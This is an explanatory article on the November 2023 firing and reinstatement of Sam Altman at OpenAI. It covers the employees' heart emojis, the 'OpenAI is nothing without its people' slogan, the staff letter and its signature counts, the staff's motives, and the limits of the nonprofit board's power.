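# "OpenAI is nothing without its people": the slogan and heart emojis of November 2023

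## The firing of Sam Altman and the first hearts, 17 to 19 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees wanted him back, and on Saturday night they began posting heart emojis on the social network X. On Monday, many of them posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and almost all of the company's employees threatened in a letter to leave. Altman had his job again by 22 November.

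At an ordinary company, big investors who disliked such a decision could have tried to replace the directors. OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so opponents of the decision had to put pressure on the board in other ways.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, days after the firing, that they had considered two other models. They saw no feasible way to start a government project, and a venture-backed start-up would have left a possible superintelligence in the hands of one profit-seeking company.

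Four years later the cost of training AI systems had outgrown the nonprofit's means, and the founders put a for-profit company underneath it. OpenAI (2019) set out the terms. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, anything above that went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Employees could hold stakes too, also with a cap. They and the investors signed paperwork that opened with big purple boxes, and agreed that the company's duty to its Charter came first even if this cost them their whole stake. (OpenAI gave up the caps in October 2025. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Our structure*, a foundation controls a company with conventional shares and a legal duty to advance its mission.)

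The Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as being "to humanity", meaning that OpenAI must put humanity's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. The principles mention employees once, in a commitment to minimize their conflicts of interest.

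A director who took all this literally could do the company great commercial damage and still be doing the job properly. Less than two months before the firing, Newton asked one of the directors, Helen Toner, on a conference stage whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if necessary, and she demurred.

Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre, was one of three outsiders on a board of six. The other outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the three held equity in OpenAI. The remaining directors were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March 2023, and Newton thought his departure had arguably tilted the board away from business interests.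 With six directors, the three outsiders had a majority if Sutskever sided with them.

The investors and employees with the most money at stake had no say in the firing. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes, had no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's more than 700 employees had a more immediate financial interest. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt.

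### The firing and the missed deadline

OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal on its website on Friday 17 November. It said the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that the board no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The four directors had signed the termination the day before the announcement, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), an article on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

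In the same announcement, the board removed Brockman as chairman but meant him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, writing to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). By his account, Sutskever had called Altman into a video meeting at noon and told him he was fired. Heath and Davis reported in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, a running feed on the technology site The Verge, that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, had also left.

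On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff with a memo. He wrote that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's finances, safety or security, and put it down to a "breakdown in communication" (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). This is unlikely to have helped the board, since employees had no stated cause for the dismissal and a senior executive had now told them that the obvious causes did not apply.

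By then the board was talking to Altman about a return. One person told The Verge that he was "ambivalent" and wanted significant changes to how the board governed (*OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*, 2023). A source close to Altman said the directors had agreed in principle to resign but then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. Pacific time deadline. Many employees had planned to resign if that deadline passed without a deal. Oreskovic could not tell whether any did.

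So the threat of a walkout existed before anybody posted a heart. Forbes reported on Saturday that some investors hoped to make the board's position untenable through a revolt of senior researchers, a lawsuit, and a refusal by Microsoft to supply computing credits. It is unknown whether those investors influenced what the staff did next.

### Saturday night on X

Altman had been talking to the board through X since the firing. In one post he joked that if he started "going off", the directors should come after him for the full value of his shares. He had no shares. On Saturday evening he wrote, "i love the openai team so much." *OpenAI*, an article in the newsletter Creator Economy, puts that post at about 9 p.m.

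The fullest account of what followed is Business Insider's *Sam Altman kicked off a flood of ❤️ emoji posts* (2023). Murati replied first, with a light blue heart. Her reply was striking for the directors, who had chosen her to replace Altman. Her earlier complaints about him were not yet public. Her X profile still listed her old title, chief technology officer.

Other staff mostly used quote-posts, which repeat another person's post with a comment added. Each one showed Altman's sentence to the employee's own followers, with a heart as the comment. Brockman posted a red heart, then quote-posted Murati's blue one with a yellow heart. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent Altman a red heart. So did Lightcap, who had sent a reassuring memo hours earlier; Romain Huet, who led work with outside developers; and Aditya Ramesh, who ran the image generator DALL-E. Dozens more joined in, from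 managers to rank-and-file engineers. Johnathan Lachman, the head of special projects, posted his heart with the words "our team spirit is just incredible."

Then the official account of the ChatGPT app posted a white heart. An employee can claim to speak only for himself, but this was the company's main product account, and whoever controlled it was taking a side against the company's directors, or at least appearing to.

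Sutskever posted nothing. He had delivered the news to Altman, he led the researchers, and Business Insider noticed his absence straight away.

It is hard to determine how many people took part. Business Insider reported "dozens" the following day. Field, writing in 2026, describes an online campaign among hundreds of employees, but her sentence covers both the hearts and the slogan that came after them.

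### What the hearts meant

Business Insider guessed that the hearts might be a coded campaign to bring Altman back, or a sign that he had already agreed to return or that the posters wanted jobs at whatever he and Brockman did next.

That night, people mostly read the hearts as good news. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor, wrote that they had led "everyone to assume" Altman was returning, but warned in the same post that there was still no deal and that he did not know what the hearts meant. The assumption was natural, since Kwon had told employees that evening that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman back, and hearts from several executives looked much like a celebration.

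Heath soon reported another explanation in the Verge feed that carried Patel's post. Multiple sources told him the hearts were a signal to the board, showing which employees would quit and go with Altman if he started another company. One of them said Brockman and Altman were the reason a "very large portion" of the staff worked there. On Sunday *It’s the endgame for Sam Altman’s potential return to OpenAI* (2023), also on The Verge, repeated the explanation, citing a source close to Altman, with the emphasis on how many employees would go.

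This reading has the best sourcing, and it fits the timing. At 5 p.m. news reports mentioned the threat of mass resignation without naming anyone, but by midnight a director could see names and job titles on X. However, the sources are anonymous, and at least one was close to Altman, who stood to gain if the board believed the threat. Someone in his camp who wanted to worry the directors on Sunday would have described Saturday's hearts this way, whatever the people posting them meant. Newton, who had no such stake, also thought that Altman had "cleverly coordinated" his posts with allies inside the company, though he did not say how he knew.

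Other reports read less into the hearts. Business Insider's *Heart emojis, confusion, and a wave of support for Sam Altman* (2023) took them as support for one another and for the two departing founders, and Popular Science's *OpenAI chaos explained* took them as support for Altman. Field describes them as backing for his reinstatement. These readings don't rule out that the hearts were also a signal to the board. But a heart was easy to post because it committed nobody to anything. An engineer might well have posted one out of affection and learned from The Verge the next day that it was being taken as a sign of readiness to quit.

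Nobody established that the colours meant anything. Business Insider raised the question on the Sunday but had no answer. Brockman's own posts suggest there was no code, since he used red and yellow hearts on the same night for what seems to be the same sentiment. When Altman (2023) announced his formal return on the afternoon of 29 November in San Francisco (30 November in Europe), he put a row of eight hearts above the news: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, black and white. One person asked what the colourful hearts were about and another asked what the black one meant, but the archived thread shows no reply to either. With so many colours, the row looks more like a thank-you to everyone than a code, but that is a guess.

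### Sunday: the board picks Emmett Shear

By midday on Sunday Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's headquarters for more talks. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) names Murati, Kwon and Lightcap as the executives who were pressing the board to resign and take Altman back. All three had posted hearts the night before, but because they were also making the demand in private, the directors did not need the hearts to know where they stood. The posts on X also showed the directors that other employees supported the three executives.

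Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, led the negotiations between the camps and wanted them finished before the stock market opened on Monday. The board's members had agreed in principle to step down and were considering possible successors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, but the sticking point was that they would not formally resign. Altman set a second 5 p.m. deadline, and a source close to him told The Verge that this one was firm, but it passed unmet, as the first had.

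Text messages made public at the 2026 trial show that Altman asked Murati that evening for a hint of which way things were heading. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes her reply, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her. In the same exchange, which ran into Monday morning, she wrote that they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's hand on AGI. Murati was reporting the directors' mood in the middle of the dispute, to the man they had fired. If her account is roughly right, though, the board had understood the message of the hearts and discounted it. The board could even claim that the Charter justified this, because its duty to humanity did not lapse when staff threatened to leave.

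Late on Sunday the board said it stood by the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati told Nadella that she was not signing the statement. The directors replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the third person to run OpenAI in three days.

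## The slogan and the staff letter, 20 to 22 November 2023

On his first night as interim chief executive, Emmett Shear went to OpenAI's offices and called a staff meeting. About a dozen people came. Others posted middle-finger emojis in the company's Slack chat, according to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article based on more than 25 interviews and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Altman had already left the building, telling Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, "I'm going to Microsoft."

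### Monday morning in San Francisco time

Just before midnight Nadella announced on X that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and he invited other OpenAI employees to join them. At about 12:24 a.m. Altman posted "the mission continues", and Nadella welcomed him as the group's chief executive. At 1:17 a.m. Brockman listed the group's initial leadership, which included the three senior researchers who had left OpenAI on Friday.

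The slogan appeared about 50 minutes later. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, has screenshots of four of the posts. Chelsea Voss posted at 2:05 a.m., Jason Wei at 2:12, Michelle Fradin at 2:16 and Maddie Simens at 2:23, all using the same six words with no full stop.

These times need converting because the screenshots are three hours ahead of San Francisco time, evidently because whoever took them was on US Eastern time. The screenshot of Voss's post, for example, reads 5:05. The timeline in Creator Economy supports this. It starts with the firing at noon, so it uses San Francisco time, and it puts Brockman's resignation at 4 p.m. on Friday (the screenshot reads 7:09), the slogan at 2 a.m. on Monday, and a post of regret by Sutskever at 5 a.m. (the screenshot reads 8:15).

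At 4:30 a.m. a frightened employee woke D'Angelo with a phone call and told him the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes. D'Angelo hung up. At 5:15 Sutskever posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." By 6:12, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of the article, The Verge had reported that hundreds of employees were threatening to resign.

The slogan appeared about two hours after Microsoft's offer and before the press had the letter. Abrams and Williams (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, dated the posts to the weekend, but may have confused them with Saturday's hearts. The difference matters because on Saturday an employee who wanted to follow Altman had no company to join, whereas by 2 a.m. on Monday Microsoft was an option.

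### Who wrote the sentence?

It is unclear who first used the slogan. People often connect it with Mira Murati, whose post was the most quoted. Fortune (2023) reproduced her post and described her as "echoing a widely held sentiment" in the company, but did not call her the slogan's author. Fortune's copy has a date but no time, so it does not show whether she posted before or after Voss. Voss's post is the earliest of four saved posts, but someone else may have posted the slogan before her.

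Later accounts add little about who wrote the slogan. Field, who went through Murati's texts and testimony from the 2026 trial, mentions the slogan but doesn't name its author. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, covers the staff letter but not the slogan.

Four people posted the same sentence within 18 minutes in the middle of the night, so they presumably didn't come up with it independently. Somebody may have proposed it in a group chat, or one person may have posted it on X and the others copied it. The screenshots fit both explanations.

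Murati was also no longer interim chief executive when she posted, though some reports said she still was. NDTV's *Nothing Without Its People* (2023) correctly called her the former interim chief.

### One sentence under many names

Murati, Lightcap and Kwon posted the sentence. So did Peter Welinder, the vice president of product, and Hyung Won Chung, a research scientist, according to MSPoweruser. Hundreds of people posted it, according to Creator Economy and to Abrams and Williams, though neither source gave an exact count.

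Abrams and Williams compared the posts to the "I'm Spartacus" scene in the 1960 film, where captured rebels all claim to be their leader so that the Romans cannot pick him out. The comparison fits the staff's solidarity but not their method, because the rebels were hiding one man, while OpenAI's staff posted the slogan under their own names and so exposed themselves to a board that still employed them.

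The repetition also made the posts easy to find. Anyone, including a director, a journalist or an undecided colleague, could search X for the six-word slogan and easily match most posters' names to a job. Saturday's hearts were hard to collect because people on X post hearts for many reasons.

Altman made the posts even easier to find. NDTV reported that he answered most of his former colleagues with a heart, after they had sent hearts to him on Saturday. Through each reply, followers of Altman who had never heard of the engineer could find the post, and the engineer could see that Altman had noticed it. In the screenshots, Voss's and Simens's posts have about 2 million views each, and Fradin's has about 70,000. Altman's replies may explain part of that gap, but the view counts are not enough to check this.

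The slogan also had a clearer meaning than a heart. It did not mention Altman or ask for anything, but two hours after Microsoft's offer, it was an argument to the directors that although they controlled OpenAI's legal entity, the people who made it worth controlling could leave. The staff made their explicit demand in the letter.

### The letter's charges

About 15 executives had made a similar threat on Friday. On a call with the directors that afternoon, from a crowded conference room, they told the board to resign that night or they would all leave. By Monday the threat had spread to the whole company.

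Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it. In his overnight texts with Murati, he asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The public version refers to the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, so it must have been written after Nadella's announcement, and Altman may have been asking about an earlier draft. The exchange shows that he had, or at least expected, a say in when the staff demanded his reinstatement, but not that he wrote any of the letter.

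Most of the employees' complaints were about how the board had acted. They wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had jeopardized their work and undermined the company's mission. They said the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and that the executives had come to see the directors as "negotiating in bad faith". They concluded that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI. They did not argue that Altman had been honest with the board, which most of them were in no position to know, so people could sign without taking a view on it.

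They also objected that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati's own signature was first on the list, which is odd because, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, she had told the directors on Saturday that she could no longer be interim chief executive. Toner testified in 2026 that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati failed to see that her own support would have legitimized it.

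The most damaging charge was that the board had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner made the remark on the Friday call, after Kwon said that it could not be the board's duty to let the company die. The New York Times, citing two people who knew of the meeting, reported that Toner said the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

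The wording matters because "could" states a principle that follows fairly directly from the Charter, while "would" makes Toner sound content to see it happen that week. Sutskever, who was on the call, later testified that she had put it even more directly than the employees did. He added that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. No recording is public, so her exact words remain uncertain. The employees quoted the remark without the question that prompted it, and hundreds of people who had not been on the call read it in that form before they signed.

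### The demands, and the word "may"

The employees wanted all the current directors to resign. They wanted the board first to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier in 2023.

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft if the board refused. Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for every OpenAI employee, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also promised to match their pay.

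Headlines generally reported this as a threat to quit, which is a fair summary but omits the hedge. The signers wrote only that they "may choose" to resign, so one who stayed on Tuesday would not have broken a promise. Two sentences later the wording is firmer: "We will take this step imminently", unless the board complies, though they gave no date. Together, the two statements let cautious employees sign while still giving the board reason to worry.

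The threat also carried risks for the people making it. Later on Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella to publicly state his support for the team, because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. She evidently did not assume that everyone who left would join Microsoft.

### Sutskever changes sides

Ilya Sutskever's name was twelfth on the letter. On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, had tearfully begged him in the office lobby to reconsider. Sutskever, who had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding in the same office, showed no emotion, but he had signed by Monday morning. Murati texted Scott that the board seemed close to resigning because "Ilya signed our petition."

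Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever, himself a board member, was now threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He had signed a statement that its members, himself included, lacked competence and judgement.

He did not take back what he had said about Altman. Before the firing he had sent the outside directors a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and in his post on Monday he regretted his part in the board's actions but did not call the memo wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at the trial he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He has also said that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about the firing. If so, he had badly misjudged their reaction.

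After Sutskever switched sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four votes. But he was the only board member who worked at OpenAI, and without him the other three could not claim to speak for its researchers.

### Counting the signatures

News reports put the number of people who signed the letter at anywhere from 490 to more than 750, mostly because people kept signing while reporters were writing. Wired reported 490 in the version excerpted in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The journalist Kara Swisher reported 505 in a post reproduced by Tech Monitor. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) cites a source who gave a figure of about 500, not counting Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap.

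Swisher reported 505 signatories out of 700 employees, or 72 percent. The staff was larger, at roughly 770 according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* and most later reports, so the early share was about 66 percent.

The number of signatures had risen above 700 by 12:41 p.m. in San Francisco, when Quinn (2023), in *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit*, passed on a New York Times report of the total. Newton wrote in Platformer that more than 95 percent of employees, or at least 732 people, had signed by mid-afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the most precise figure for the end of the day, 747 out of 770, or 97 percent.

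Two figures seem inconsistent with the others. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725", which is a minimum and probably an older count. Field's "more than 750" covers the following days, so a few more people may have signed after Monday, or she may have rounded up.

The later totals mostly came from unnamed people with access to the list, and the screenshot of the letter that circulated on X shows only the first twelve names. More people signed the letter than posted the slogan, and the letter contained an explicit threat, but the slogan posts let outsiders see for themselves who some of the signatories were.

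### The deal

The directors did not give in on Monday. Late that day, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Meanwhile, OpenAI's venture capital investors were looking for a legal way to force a reversal, and one person at a fund said a lawsuit could come the next day.

On Tuesday D'Angelo talked with Altman and proposed Larry Summers, the economist and former Treasury secretary, as a director. Altman liked the idea, and Summers then spoke with both of them and with Nadella. They had a deal by late evening, and OpenAI announced it at about 10 p.m. Pacific time, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast.

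The New York Times reconstruction attributes the board's change of course to Nadella's offer and the letter, which together put OpenAI's survival in doubt, and does not mention the slogan. That seems about right. Microsoft gave the employees somewhere to go, and the directors could see from the letter how many might go there. The investors added the prospect of a lawsuit, but they could not remove a director, and their objections on Saturday had not been enough. The slogan could have helped indirectly, if seeing colleagues post it at 2 a.m. persuaded people to sign, but nobody has shown that it did.

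The employees got only part of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor joined the board, but Hurd did not. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the employees had wanted every director gone. Altman gave up his demand for a board seat. He also accepted an independent investigation into his leadership and dismissal, which the employees had not demanded. Brockman posted a group photo of smiling staff with the words "We are so back".

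## Why staff joined in, and what it showed about the board's power

Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the staff letter, though not necessarily for the same reason. People outside the company began guessing at the signers' motives that week, and some employees have since explained themselves under oath. Much of that evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

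### Loyalty and anger

Many employees liked Altman and thought he was good at the job. He had also helped choose them; he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire himself.

The way the board fired Altman gave even indifferent employees a reason to object. One person who worked in finance pointed out at the time that after lay-offs there, managers had gathered the rest of the team the same day to explain. An engineer who saw the board fire the chief executive without giving a reason might wonder how it would treat anyone else. Others replied that judging the chief executive is a board's main job, so an engineer could learn little about their own position from his dismissal. That is true, but employees could accept the board's right to fire Altman and still want to know why it did.

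Another argument from that week compared OpenAI's staff to an imagined engineer at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In the scenario, the government charges Musk with fraud, and SpaceX's directors remove him and promote Gwynne Shotwell, whom the engineer likes. Shotwell then resigns in protest and signs a letter demanding Musk's return, as does a director who voted to fire him. A colleague sends the engineer the letter. Shotwell stands for Murati and the director for Sutskever. The engineer could understandably sign without being greedy or blindly loyal to Musk.

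The comparison leaves out that the SpaceX engineer knows what Musk is accused of, while OpenAI's employees had only a phrase about candour. If anything, that gave them a better reason to sign. But OpenAI's directors, unlike SpaceX's, had a Charter that required them to put humanity ahead of the company. Employees had accepted stakes on those terms, so they had less excuse to be surprised when the board acted against the company's commercial interest.

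Altman's side may also have encouraged the anger. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, and many employees would have been angry without such calls.

### Money

The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back quickly, whatever they thought of him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) argued that most of them preferred a conventional start-up to a slow, cautious research lab, partly because their equity in a start-up would be worth millions of dollars. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Few employees can have had that much to lose in 2023, because Achiam had been there since at least 2018 and OpenAI's valuation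 had grown about tenfold since the share sale.

Signing looked financially safe either way. If the board gave in, the sale could go ahead, and if it didn't, Microsoft had promised everyone a job at matching pay. Employees who stayed at OpenAI after nearly everyone else left would have faced the most risk.

The letter was in the employees' financial interest, but that does not show they signed for the money, because someone who cared only about Altman would have signed it too. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever about this in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), and Sutskever said he had not worried that weekend about losing his equity. This is weak evidence, since few people would admit under oath that they had signed for the money.

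### Fear that OpenAI would fall apart

Sutskever said he had acted to save the company, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for backing Altman. According to a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* (2026), she supported his return only because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse into Microsoft. She understood that his return was the best way for the company to "not disintegrate".

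Campbell's reasoning shows how someone worried about safety could side against the directors whose job was to protect it. The report does not quote her on why Microsoft would have been worse, but an obvious reason is that OpenAI still had its Charter and a nonprofit in control, and a Microsoft research group would have had neither. Other people argued for signing at the time because, if nearly everyone was leaving for Microsoft, a safety researcher could do more good there than in an empty OpenAI.

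The board had also given these employees little reason to support it. Lightcap had told them that the firing was not about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated, also concluded that product safety was not the reason. Toner testified that the directors had worried mainly about Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors.

Each employee could reasonably fear that OpenAI would collapse, even if the main threat to the company was the employees' own threat to leave, because no single engineer could stop the others from going. Altman's side was preparing somewhere for them to go even before Microsoft's offer. Brockman told Farnam Street that a backup company called "Phoenix" took shape at Altman's house the morning after the firing.

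### Murati's two roles

Murati helped build the case against Altman, and then she put her name first on the letter demanding his return. Sutskever's memo to the outside directors ran to 52 pages, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from her. They included her review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Murati was Sutskever's only source for several of his charges, and he didn't check them with the other people involved. He said it hadn't occurred to him to do so and that he "fully believed" her.

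In 2026 she made similar complaints under oath. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). Altman rejected such descriptions, telling the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

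But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Murati's testimony best fits a charitable reading, in which she documented Altman's faults because she wanted the directors to rein him in, and was then appalled when they fired him with no plan for keeping the staff. A less charitable reading is that she went along with the board on Friday and changed sides when she saw who was winning, but she posted her first heart rather early for that, on Saturday night, when the outcome was still open. Sutskever wanted Altman fired. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo but wasn't sure, so it is unclear how much she knew about what her screenshots would be used for.

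Whatever her reasons, her signature may have misled her colleagues. The employees complained in the letter that the directors had produced no written evidence, but she had supplied most of the screenshots in the directors' main document. An engineer who saw her name at the top of the letter could reasonably conclude that someone in a position to know had found nothing seriously wrong.

### Pressure to sign

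Sceptics at the time compared the near-unanimous signing of the letter to election results in communist countries. They argued that anyone who had not signed would stand out as an opponent if Altman came back. Others noted that managers tended to hold the most stock, so a boss asking an employee to sign might have a lot of money at stake.

The best evidence of pressure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, a group looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that he had not signed the letter "despite pressure to do so". Very few others refused, and he thought the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, both prominent researchers.

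Aschenbrenner agreed with the letter's main demand. By Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. But he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. Its public version did ask for two new "lead independent directors", so he may have meant that two were not enough, or he may have seen an earlier draft.

OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He says a company lawyer first asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been "up to" during the board crisis. The company's stated reason was a leak, and he says it also cited a security memo he had sent to directors. This is one man's account of his own dismissal, and he did not say who had pressed him to sign or how. But he turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than accept an exit agreement. Former employees who accepted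 such agreements had promised not to criticize OpenAI, so the shortage of similar stories is weak evidence that nobody else felt pressure.

Someone who doubted Altman could still decide to sign the letter. Suppose an engineer hopes the board will win. Signing will be a little awkward if the board holds out, because the directors will remember the threat, but refusing will be more awkward if Altman returns, because he will know who refused.

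| | The board holds out | Altman returns |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer signs | 7 | 6 |
| The engineer refuses | 10 | 4 |

One signature among 770 hardly affects whether Altman returns, so the engineer treats the chance of his return, *q*, as fixed. On average, signing is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 7 − *q*, and refusing is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 10 − 6*q*. Signing is therefore better when *q* is above 0.6.

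Early on, with few names on the letter, the engineer might put *q* at 0.2, and refusing scores 8.8 against 6.8 for signing. With more than 700 names, *q* might be 0.9, and signing scores 6.1 against 4.6 for refusing. The engineer's opinion of Altman has not improved, and they would still prefer the board to win. Anyone who also fears being left behind in an empty office will sign sooner.

The situation was closer to a bank run than to a prisoner's dilemma, as some people called it at the time. Leaving your money in a bank is sensible while everyone else does, but foolish once they are queuing to withdraw theirs, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each person does best by betraying the others whatever they do.

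### What 95 percent support meant

In his June 2024 newsletter *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Aschenbrenner's story that many employees had probably signed to protect themselves, and that talk of "95% approval" was therefore meaningless. He is right that the final count doesn't distinguish supporters from doubters who signed because they were worried. It includes Sutskever, who had written that Altman showed a pattern of lying, but not Aschenbrenner, who wanted the board to resign.

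The signatures are still some evidence of what staff wanted, so "meaningless" goes too far. In the invented example, the first signers have to sign while the board still looks likely to win, so they must really want Altman back or the directors gone. At OpenAI, about 500 people had signed by the time the first reports appeared on Monday morning. They felt some pressure too, with so many executives at the top of the list, but less than the last 200 did. The early count is probably a better measure of conviction than the final one, and it was already a clear majority of the staff.

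The people who have explained in detail why they joined in are also an unusual group. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for witnesses with complaints about Altman, and an engineer who simply liked him would have been of little use to them.

### The board's failure to explain itself

The BBC's *OpenAI: A triumph of people power* (2023) credited the employees with the victory. It compared the hearts to the saluting emoji that laid-off Twitter staff had posted a year earlier, after Musk bought the company. Unlike those Twitter staff, OpenAI's employees could still refuse to work, and a rich company was offering to hire them. The OpenAI employees' power faded after the crisis, since they won no seat on the new board.

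Others blamed the outcome on the directors' mistakes. Sutskever testified that the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Toner gave her first long public explanation only in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that after she co-wrote a paper rating rival Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

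It is hard to know whether this would have won over many employees in November 2023. Toner said that Altman could always explain away any single incident. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, by then on the board, gave a similar explanation for ChatGPT in their 2024 reply to her, describing it as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". A case made of many small incidents needs documents to support it, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as their source.

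Some people asked why the board had not waited a few weeks, until the share sale was complete and employees had less to lose. The directors had reason to hurry. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think the votes were there until several directors left. If Altman had forced Toner out and filled her seat with an ally, the votes would have been gone again. Sutskever also feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". These concerns explain the secrecy before the firing, but not why the directors told the staff so little afterwards, when Altman already knew.

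### A board built to resist investors

McCauley testified that she had joined an organization "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure worked in the narrow sense that no investor could vote her out. But OpenAI had also given its employees stakes in the company, so the people the board most needed shared the investors' interest in Altman's return. Unlike the investors, they could take much of the company's value with them if they left.

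David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make anybody work for his successor.

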